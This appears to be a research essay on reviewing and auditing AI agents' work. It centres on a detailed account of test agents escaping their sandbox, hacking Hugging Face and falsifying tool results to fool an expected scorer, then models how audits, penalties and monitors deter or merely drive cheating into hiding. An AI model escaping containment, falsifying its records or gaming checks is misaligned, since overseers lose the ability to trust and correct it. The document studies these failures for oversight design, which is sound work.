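Song calls for an experiment that varies the author model, the reviewer model and the context separately. Researchers could extend that design to evidence, method and incentives to measure how much each kind of difference helps reviewers catch missed faults. They would plant faults in realistic agent work, collect the ones that a first checker missed, and mix them with sound work. Other reviewers would then examine the mixture while the researchers changed one thing at a time: whether the reviewer sees the agent's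 explanation or the original records, whether it can run the code, which company made it, and what it is rewarded for. The models should be equally accurate on their own, and each review should cost the same. The researchers would compare the share of missed faults that each reviewer catches and the number of false alarms it raises.

This would take a much larger experiment than Song's. Researchers would need about 300 missed faults per reviewer, if the two reviewed separate sets, to distinguish reliably between a reviewer that catches 20% of them and one that catches 30%. If the initial checker misses 10% of faults, they would have to plant about 3,000 for each reviewer. AI models can plant that many cheaply, but planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The researchers should therefore include some real faults that were discovered only after people had started using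 the work.

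## Can the record of a run be believed, and read in time?

Companies seldom publish faults they found late, but one case from July 2026 is unusually well documented. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. Some tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They used OpenAI's shared package service to leave each other messages, reached the internet through it, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online.

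OpenAI later brought in METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Within hours of finding each other, the agents could produce the right flag for any task. But they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer, although OpenAI had never set up such a check. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

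This is close to a worst case for later review. The agents were skilled at hacking, had a reason to falsify their transcripts, and wrote far more than anyone could read. An agent that fixes payment code is much less likely to cause these problems. OpenAI did keep the transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, so outsiders could see both what the records contained and how long people took to act on it.

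### Signs that people saw and misjudged

OpenAI gives the following timeline in its August technical report.

| Date | What OpenAI had | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
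| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Rebuilt the service, then restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Transcripts and messages recorded the intrusion into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI-driven attacker had broken in | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
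| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and made the link |

In May, June and early July, people at OpenAI saw the evidence and misjudged it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, describes the May episode as a decision neither to interfere nor to tell anyone more senior. OpenAI itself says only that a team observed the activity. By 27 June the responders knew which test was responsible and how the agents were communicating. The alert was for agents scanning a network, which may have looked normal in a hacking test.

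On 5 July OpenAI treated the incident as a software flaw. It closed the route the agents had used, but its incident response leaders did not realise how significant the messages were. Agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight on 8 July, soon after the tests restarted.

The next delay happened because nobody was reading the records at all. Just over eight days passed between the first breach of Hugging Face and the alert on 19 July. The transcripts described the attack in detail, but OpenAI mainly monitored agents' reasoning in internal coding work, not in research tests. Even the 19 July alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not about Hugging Face.

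Missing data explains only the last few days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack but could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI had the attackers' transcripts but had not connected them with the disclosure. When OpenAI asked about the credentials, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's shared service in its own records.

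About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the link, and OpenAI spent at most the last four days waiting for another company's data. For most of the remaining time, it had evidence that people had misjudged or not read, so a more complete log would have made little difference. Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

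### A true record of a false result

METR and Redwood examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 of them, or over 7%. In one, an agent ran a harmless command that should have printed a certain word, but the transcript shows another word that the agent had substituted. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests like this one. The agents were developing a way to make a flag they had obtained by cheating look as if they had earned it.

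OpenAI seems to contradict this when it states that no attempt it observed to manipulate the tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log entry. The logging system recorded the results it received, but an agent had made some of them up. A monitor reading the same transcripts would still have read false results, so OpenAI's statement is reassuring about edited logs but not about made-up results.

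At the shop, an agent could use its own small program to intercept requests to the payment service and answer each one with "refund sent". Even a tamper-evident log would then record refunds that no customer had received, and only the bank's list would expose them.

The agents also tried to change their records afterwards by editing the log files they could reach. These edits did not affect the transcripts that METR read, because a separate system wrote them. METR found no successful later edits to the transcripts or the message board, but it could not rule them out, especially after 13 July, when agents took over more of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to change it fairly easily.

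METR has a reasonable argument that nothing much worse went unnoticed. Crude tests are far from a forgery that leaves no trace, and agents working towards such a forgery would probably have left some attempts of middling quality, but METR found none. However, an earlier search for deception missed all the falsified results, and the later search that found the 96 cases missed one that METR already knew about, so the true figure is probably higher than 7%.

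The agents planned openly, which helped the investigators. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and the same transcripts recorded this reasoning. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer and seldom wrote about deceiving people. Falsifying the results also took some preparation, which the transcripts showed.

### Tracing 100 messages

A transcript can also mislead because it is incomplete. To measure how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board and had AI analysts search the transcripts for the action that sent each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages. For six, they identified the agent but not the action, mostly because a transcript ended too early or because the agent's computing environment had reset and wiped some recent activity. They could not find the sender of the remaining message.

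METR concludes that its transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This estimate is based on a sample of 100, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The sample came from the board, so it could not include messages that agents had sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the shared service. METR also found agents exchanging some files through outside websites.

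The first records METR received were much less complete. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tried to trace 15 messages about Hugging Face and at first found the senders of only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, chosen by a simple search for the board's address. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully falsified tool results.

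How investigators select records can matter more than whether anyone has tampered with them. OpenAI's first selection was a sensible way to find the steps of a break-in, but it left out most of the work that led up to the break-in. Investigators could discover this kind of gap with little effort by tracing a few randomly chosen events before they begin their main analysis.

The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so METR had to estimate the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When METR tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The investigators spent some of their few days on this work, which OpenAI could have spared them by storing a time with every action.

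### Six days and $400,000

Three researchers did the investigation in six days at OpenAI, over three visits. Besides the transcripts, they had 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the researchers had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

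That comes to about $300 for each transcript, although some of the money went on analysing the messages. Routine monitoring costs far less, because ordinary runs are shorter and the check is simpler. But a company that stores everything and plans to investigate only when something goes wrong should expect the investigation to be expensive.

The AI analysts were also unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. The researchers checked what they could, but METR expects that some errors remain.

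The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

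GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the researchers were using a model to investigate other copies of itself. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. A different model might have shared fewer of GPT-5.6 Sol's blind spots. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but six days was far too little time for people to read everything.

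Hugging Face had an easier job than METR. It used AI analysts to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, and reports that this took hours instead of days. Its log was much smaller, and it mainly needed to know what the attackers had done and which credentials they had touched. METR was also trying to work out why the agents had acted as they did, which is much harder to establish from a log.

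Safety filters on AI models hindered both investigations. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it access without those filters. An organisation that plans to rely on AI to read its records should test a suitable model before an emergency.

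### Who chose the evidence

OpenAI decided what the outside investigation would cover. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Almost all the records METR saw were from 7 July or later. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation lists other exclusions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's own investigation was effective. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. They also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had shut down.

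OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the removals mentioned in the text. METR accepted no payment beyond the free credits. It acknowledges that it was wary of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

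Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that a company with a financial interest in the outcome chose the investigators and what they saw. They also quote METR's Ajeya Cotra, who argued that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering this access. The objection is fair. OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice, and the extra data led to findings that were more embarrassing for the company, but it could have stopped after the first visit, when METR had a small part of the evidence.

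Critics also wanted more from OpenAI's own report. Forlini points out that it omits the instructions given to the agents and contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's later technical account includes code and evidence from its systems. Mowshowitz complains that it quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The lack of the employees' reasoning is the more serious gap for later review, because the longest delays came from human decisions in May, June and early July, and outsiders still don't know why people made them.

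### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

The agents ran without some of OpenAI's usual safeguards, including the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI argues that these safeguards would have flagged the agents' conduct as unsafe. METR did not test this, but thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

OpenAI's other evidence is promising but limited. In preliminary experiments, models attacked infrastructure less than 1% as often when they had the harness and instructions that OpenAI uses in Codex. That would be a large improvement for a single agent. It may not be enough for a large group, because one agent found the working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with all the others. If there had been seven attackers instead of 700, one of them might still have found the credentials, though the seven might never have found each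 other.

OpenAI also tried auto-review, the gate it uses in Codex, on some of the runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI has not published the number of runs or the false-alarm rate. Flagging most of the dangerous actions is enough only if an early flag stops the run, because these agents were unusually persistent and would probably have kept trying after a refusal.

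OpenAI reports that its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI improved its detection after studying this incident, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of attack. The security team had also already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but the run continued.

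OpenAI has since changed what should happen after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitor finding something worrying. If the staff responding to a serious alert can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the responders in June would have had to show that the run was harmless to let it continue. This change is probably more important than a better monitor, although OpenAI has published the targets without figures on how often it meets them.

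These safeguards are more reassuring for the shop than for OpenAI's own researchers, who sometimes need to test models without the instructions and filters that Codex includes by default. OpenAI is therefore extending its monitoring to research runs and aims to cover every run in which a model can use tools.

### Evidence that would settle it

Comparing records from two organisations would test completeness better than METR's sample of messages, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. An outsider could draw 200 random actions from Hugging Face's log and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. If all 200 were there, the outsider could be 95% confident that less than about 1.5% of the logged actions were missing from the transcripts (by the 3/*n* rule). Hugging Face's log may have gaps too, but they are unlikely to be in the same places. The comparison would also help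 expose staged results, since an agent that falsifies its own transcript doesn't usually control the other organisation's records.

GovAI already wants companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection. To show whether people can read the records in time, companies should also publish when someone understood the first alert and when the activity stopped. An average that covered only the five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July would leave out the eight days before it. The figures would also have to include incidents that outsiders discovered first, since those are likely to have the longest delays.

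Outside researchers could test the current monitor by hiding new staged incidents among ordinary research runs, without telling the staff who respond to alerts. Some incidents should include falsified tool results, and some should differ from anything that happened in July. The researchers would measure the miss rate, the false-alarm rate, and how long the staff took to stop each run. A test on the July transcripts alone would be too easy, because OpenAI has already studied them closely.

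The shop can do a small version of this with a notebook. For every wrong refund, the developer writes down when the agent sent it, when someone first saw a sign of it, and when someone realised what the sign meant. If it usually takes longer to understand the sign than to see it in the first place, the developer needs a rule for when to stop the agent more than a better log.

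## How much work must be checked, and does checking change behaviour?

The developer's notebook can include only refunds that somebody has checked, and a busier company would soon fall behind on checking. Suppose its agents return 200 changes a day and its reviewers can check 50. The backlog grows by 150 a day. After a five-day week it holds 750 changes, so if the reviewers start with the oldest, the next change to arrive waits 15 working days. After four weeks the wait is 60 working days. A second review team of the same size would only slow the growth to 100 a day.

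Backlogs like this already exist. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) gives the security firm VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Some of the 4,866 may be minor, or already fixed without an update to the ledger, but somebody has to look at each one to find out.

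STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition by November 2026, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits each author to five submissions and asks for a video in which an author explains the work. The limit reduces the number of submissions, and the video makes authors do some of the checking. A company could similarly cap the number of changes its agents submit each day and reject any that lack evidence a reviewer can check quickly.

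Using AI to sort the work may only move the backlog to the people who review what it flags. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, an economic model of a regulator and a firm, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) found that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When there are too few people to review what the AI flags, its false alarms matter as much as its ability to detect violations. AI reviewers can also run short of capacity. Hall and Thompson note that METR's investigators had to ask OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute.

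### Checking a few at random

Many people therefore propose random audits, in which reviewers fully check outputs chosen at random, without the agent knowing beforehand which ones. With the company's 50 daily checks, each change would have a 25% chance of a proper review, and nobody would try to review them all.

Checking a random sample lets the company estimate how many of the unread changes are faulty. If the reviewers audit 1,000 changes in a month and find 20 faulty, the fault rate is about 2%, and very probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. The 3,000 changes that nobody read should then contain about 60 faulty ones. Reviewers who picked the changes that looked suspicious would probably find more than 20 faulty, but they couldn't work out how many remained.

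But those 60 faults stay in use. An audit of a quarter of the work directly catches at most a quarter of the faults, so supporters of rare audits also rely on the prospect of an audit to change what agents do. That can work only for faults that involve some choice, such as taking a forbidden short cut. It won't stop an agent from misunderstanding late replies from the bank, however often its work is audited.

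### When an audit deters

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that a penalty deters when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so a severe penalty can make up for rare inspection. For an agent that may hide what it did, the condition is

audit chance × chance that the evidence survives × penalty > gain.

A penalty here means a lower score in training, where the developer adjusts the model to repeat whatever scores well. The condition doesn't require the agent to fear anything.

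With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 20, the audit chance times the survival chance has to exceed 5% to deter the agent. If the evidence always survives, auditing just over 5% of the work is enough. If it survives a fifth of the time, the company has to audit more than 25%. If it survives only 4% of the time, the required rate is 125%, so even checking everything would not be enough. Raising the penalty to 100 would lower that rate to 25%, but no penalty deters the agent if the evidence never survives.

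*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) turns this kind of reasoning into a method for planning audits. Its main example is a hospital that can't check every access to patient records. The hospital chooses how likely it is to audit each kind of access and how heavily to punish violations. Punishment also harms the hospital, because a fearful workplace is less productive. The employee then learns the plan and picks the violation that benefits them most. Since the calculation assumes that the employee knows the odds of an audit, the hospital can publish them.

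A simplified example with two kinds of work shows why splitting audits evenly can fail. Suppose the shop's developer can audit one job a day, either a refund or a change to a receipt. Cheating gains 6 on a refund and 2 on a receipt, but an audited cheat loses that gain and incurs a penalty of 4. If a coin toss decides which job to audit, cheating on a refund gains 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average, so it is worthwhile. If the developer audits the refund on 65% of days and the receipt on the rest, cheating on a refund averages 0.35 × 6 − 0.65 × 4 = −0.5 and cheating on a receipt averages 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.1. Neither is worthwhile, although the number of audits is the same.

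### Fewer violations, better hidden

These calculations fix the chance that evidence survives. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) let the agent influence that chance. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and if it chooses the unauthorised one, it decides how much effort to spend on hiding it. The provider writes the agent's training objective, sets the size of the penalties and commits in advance to the probabilities with which it will randomly select audits. The agent knows these probabilities and chooses whatever gives it the highest expected payoff. There are different types of agent, and the provider wants to deter all of them from taking the unauthorised action.

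More auditing then leads some violators to stop and the others to hide their violations better. In an invented company with 100 agents, a forbidden shortcut is worth 2 to 60 of them and 3 to the other 40. The penalty is 20. An agent can give up 1.5 to hide the evidence well enough that it survives only a fifth of the time.

| Audit rate | Expected cost of cheating openly | Expected cost of cheating and hiding it | Who cheats | Cheats caught |
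|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1.7 | All 100, openly | 5 |
| 20% | 4 | 2.3 | Forty, all hiding it | 1.6 on average |

Quadrupling the number of audits reduces cheating by 60%, but the chance of catching any one cheat falls from 5% to 4%. The company's own figures would also be misleading, because the share of audits that find a cheat falls from 100% to 8% even though 40% of the agents are still cheating.

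Gans and Holden prove that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. The evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must be unable to learn before acting which jobs the provider will audit, and the provider must be able to impose a penalty greater than the loss of the task's reward. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than the violation is worth, no penalty or audit rate will deter every type. In the invented company, an agent that could remove all the evidence for 1.5 would still take a short cut worth 3.

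In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) studied people who misreport their circumstances to claim benefits, and found that a larger penalty can only help the auditor. They assumed that an audit always exposes a false claim. That may be reasonable when the auditor is checking a bank balance, but it is a much stronger assumption for an AI agent that can write to its own records.

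### Credit for stopping

The size of the penalty matters most when a task is impossible. Suppose success earns 1, stopping earns nothing, and an agent caught cheating loses only the reward. An agent that expects an audit to catch it 90% of the time still earns 0.1 on average by cheating, which is better than stopping. If an honest "I can't do this" earns 0.3, cheating has the higher average reward only when the chance of detection is below 70%. A modest credit for stopping therefore deters cheating as much as a large improvement in detection would.

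Gans and Holden think this explains much of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents expected to be disqualified if an audit caught them, but they would lose only credit they could not earn honestly. Evidence of the main violation survived, but in Gans and Holden's account the penalty was too small, and the agents could benefit from learning about the scoring method because it was fixed in advance.

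The same incident suggests that expecting a check can provoke misconduct. Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, models the agents' decision to join the attack. They already had the answers and were looking for a way past the check they expected, so an agent certain that there was no check had no reason to attack. In the model, nobody attacks unless their confidence in a check exceeds

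perceived risk ÷ (perceived risk + ability to alter the record).

If the risk is 1 and the ability is 4, in invented units, the threshold is 20%. If agents can't alter the record at all, the threshold is 100%, and no agent attacks, however sure it is that there will be a check. Graber had to revise the model several times to fit what happened, and the model doesn't explain the few agents whose discoveries made the attack possible. The agents' belief was wrong but reasonable, since the published description of the test included such a check.

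### Keeping the draw secret

An agent may know that the developer audits one refund in 20, but it must not know which one. In *Blindfold*, Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) simulated 500 runs with an audit rate of 20% and told an artificial adversary which runs the auditor would check. The adversary attempted a violation in 79.2% of runs, all of them unaudited. The violation rate estimated from the audits was therefore 0%, and the upper end of its 95% confidence range was only 6.1%.

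This was a deliberately extreme case. In general, the estimate can fall short of the true rate by at most

(1 − audit rate) × how well the agent can tell,

where the last term is 0 if the agent has no clue and 1 if it always knows. With a 20% audit rate, an agent with a score of 0.1 could hide violations in up to 8% of runs. More auditing doesn't solve the problem. At a rate of 50% and with a perfect leak, the estimate could still be 50 percentage points too low.

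Small signs can reveal to an agent that it is being audited. On a monitor that Zhu and colleagues built, an audit did not change the agent's results but added a small delay. An agent could make the delay easier to notice by reading more material, which raised its possible score from at most 0.044 to at least 0.91. They did not find a real model exploiting the delay. GPT-4.1 mini's violation rate was 7.5 percentage points lower when it saw an audit notice, but only after a planted instruction told it to look for one.

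An advantage of checking late is that the developer can choose which refunds to audit after the agent has sent them, so the choice can't leak in time to affect them. On Friday the developer could roll a twenty-sided die for each refund and investigate every one that comes up 20. Choosing at random matters because a developer who picks by instinct may always pick refunds above £40, and an agent that keeps notes from week to week could learn the habit. An action gate has to choose which refunds to check before the agent sends them, so its choice could leak in time.

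### Do agents respond to the threat of a check?

All these models assume an agent that weighs up losses and gains, and real agents do this only loosely. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compares a computed, perfectly calculating agent with real language models. The task was to report which factors had influenced an answer. When claiming more importance for a factor raised the chance of an audit, the calculating agent left out 36.9% of the factors. When the chance of an audit didn't depend on its report, it told the truth about all of them. A mixed rule, which kept the chance of an audit at 10% or more whatever the agent reported, restored about 98% of truthful reporting. The real language models adapted much less, unless the researchers gave them a table of the rewards.

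The shop's developer can't retrain the agent, only warn it about audits, and it isn't clear that a warning helps. In coding tasks described in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a threat of review deterred only one of the models registered for the main test. One sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in every model, even under pressure. So the developer should first write "refund only where the bank's list shows two charges for the same order", and add the warning about audits if there is room. The agents in that study could not alter their logs, but 22% of their reports described rule-breaking code as compliant, which would have misled an auditor who read only the reports.

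Models also differ in how they respond to oversight. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had AI agents set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. Such agents tend to drift towards prices above the competitive level. A veto on high prices brought Claude Sonnet 4 down to the competitive price. DeepSeek-Chat V3 responded more to a request to revise its price, and GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices high under every intervention. An audit rate that works for one model may likewise have no effect on its replacement. The certainty of being caught deters people more than severe punishment does, but *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cautions against assuming that this holds for AI agents.

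### What penalties do in training

A company that trains models can use penalties in training to change how they behave. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) examines what happens when a developer finds cheating and starts withholding the reward whenever a monitor detects it. In the paper's mathematical model, completing a task earns 1, and each action subtracts its own amount from the payoff. The following figures are invented: the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, honest work subtracts 0.2, cheating subtracts 0.05, and hiding it subtracts another 0.05.

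| Action | Average payoff before the penalty | Average payoff after it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a task the agent can do | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cheating openly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cheating and hiding it | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |

Before the penalty, open cheating earns the most reward on every task. After it, honest work earns the most on tasks the agent knows it can do, so the penalty works there. On impossible tasks, hidden cheating earns the most instead, and it would stop being worthwhile only if the monitor caught more than 90% of it. An agent that is unsure whether a task is possible hides its cheating once it puts the chance that the task is impossible above 25%. Because the monitor then raises fewer flags, the developer may well conclude that the cheating has stopped.

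Hochberg considers two remedies. The developer can fix the test so that cheating gets no reward, whether or not it is caught, or can reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible. In this example, the reward for reporting has to be more than 0.60. Rewarding these reports means that somebody has to check a sample of them, and the agent will probably give up on some hard tasks it could have done. In some of the simulations, this reward worked much better when training introduced it before the penalty.

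*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar result at Google, from a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for short cuts to the model's written reasoning. Short cuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty would have seemed to work if only the openly discussed short cuts had been counted.

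Other evidence favours penalties. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which models learned to write code that passed a visible test, with further tests withheld. These runs penalised the model when a probe of its internal activity detected deception, and another 29 runs had no penalty. A gap of over 30 percentage points between the visible and withheld test results suggests that a model had learned to pass the visible test without solving the problem. Gaps this large appeared in 72% of runs with no penalty, 53% with a small one, 34% with a medium one and 14% with the largest. If penalties mainly taught models to hide cheating, large gaps should not have become less common as the penalty grew. The probe was still unreliable, since 19 of the 67 runs that looked clean on two versions of it had a large gap. The penalties were also in place throughout training, so the runs don't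 test Hochberg's case, in which a developer adds a penalty after finding cheating.

These results are compatible if a penalty's effect depends on what triggers it. Google's model could avoid the penalty by leaving something out of its reasoning, which is easy to do. OpenAI doesn't reduce the reward when its misalignment monitors flag a training run, because doing so might teach models to hide from the monitors. But deterrence requires some penalty. A sensible compromise is to base penalties on evidence the agent didn't write, such as hidden tests or the bank's list, and to use the reasoning only to find out what went wrong. This approach would lose little, at least for now. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined 6,743 trials in which agents recommended suppliers that a rule excluded, and in 96% of them the agent mentioned that rule in its stated reasoning.

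### Spending fifty checks

Since audits deter unreliably, the company should use most of its 50 daily checks to catch the faults that would cost most. The value of checking a change is roughly

chance of a fault × cost if nobody finds it × chance that the check finds it.

Suppose the 200 changes fall into three kinds, every check takes the same time, and a check finds 80% of faults. These figures are again invented.

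| Kind of change | Number a day | Chance of a fault | Cost of a missed fault | Expected loss per change | Checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment code | 10 | 5% | £2,000 | £100 | 10 |
| New features | 30 | 10% | £200 | £20 | 30 |
| Wording | 160 | 2% | £10 | £0.20 | 10, at random |

This plan prevents about £1,280 of expected losses a day, whereas 50 checks chosen uniformly at random would prevent about £330. The ten random checks of wording prevent less than £2 a day, but they are worth keeping because the fault rates in the table are guesses, and a wrong guess about the largest group could be expensive. After 30 working days, the company will have audited 300 wording changes. If all are sound, the 3/*n* bound puts the fault rate below about 1%.

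The random checks can also catch changes sorted into the wrong category. If the agent labels its own changes, a payment change labelled "wording" would avoid review entirely without these checks. Ten checks among 160 changes is a rate of 6.25%, just above the 5% threshold in the earlier example, provided the evidence survives. A program that categorises changes by which files they affect would be more reliable than the agent's own labels.

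The company should also reallocate checks when it doesn't know the fault rates, as happens after an update to the model. It will then learn more from the first 20 or 30 checks of each kind of work than from the next hundred. It could make room for those checks by checking fewer new features for a few days. If payment changes rose above 50 a day, no allocation would be enough, and the company would have to slow the agents down or hold changes back until someone had read them.

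### Field data that would test it

Nearly all the evidence on deterrence comes from equations, simulations and short experiments. A company with many similar jobs could test it by randomly assigning each job to an audit rate of, say, 5% or 25%, and telling the agents the rate but not which jobs will be audited. A separate team would then fully check the same number of randomly chosen jobs from each group, using records the agents can't access. If audits deter violations, this team will find fewer in the 25% group. If audits mainly encourage hiding, the team will find about as many in both groups, but the ordinary audits will miss more of those in the 25% group. To distinguish reliably between violation rates of 2% and 1%, the team would have to check about 4,600 jobs, half from each group, which would take 92 days at 50 checks a day.

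Testing a penalty used in training takes a different comparison, which only the model's developer can make. Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor that triggers the penalty with one kept out of training. Suppose the training monitor catches 30% of hidden cheating and the separate one catches 80%. If 10% of runs contain hidden cheating, they will flag 3% and 8% of runs. If the penalty removed the cheating, both should fall to about zero, apart from false alarms. The comparison fails if the model has learned to evade both monitors, or if it recognises the check. Developers already have most of the data for this comparison. Hochberg wants them to tell an outside body about each fix and whether an independent monitor confirmed it.
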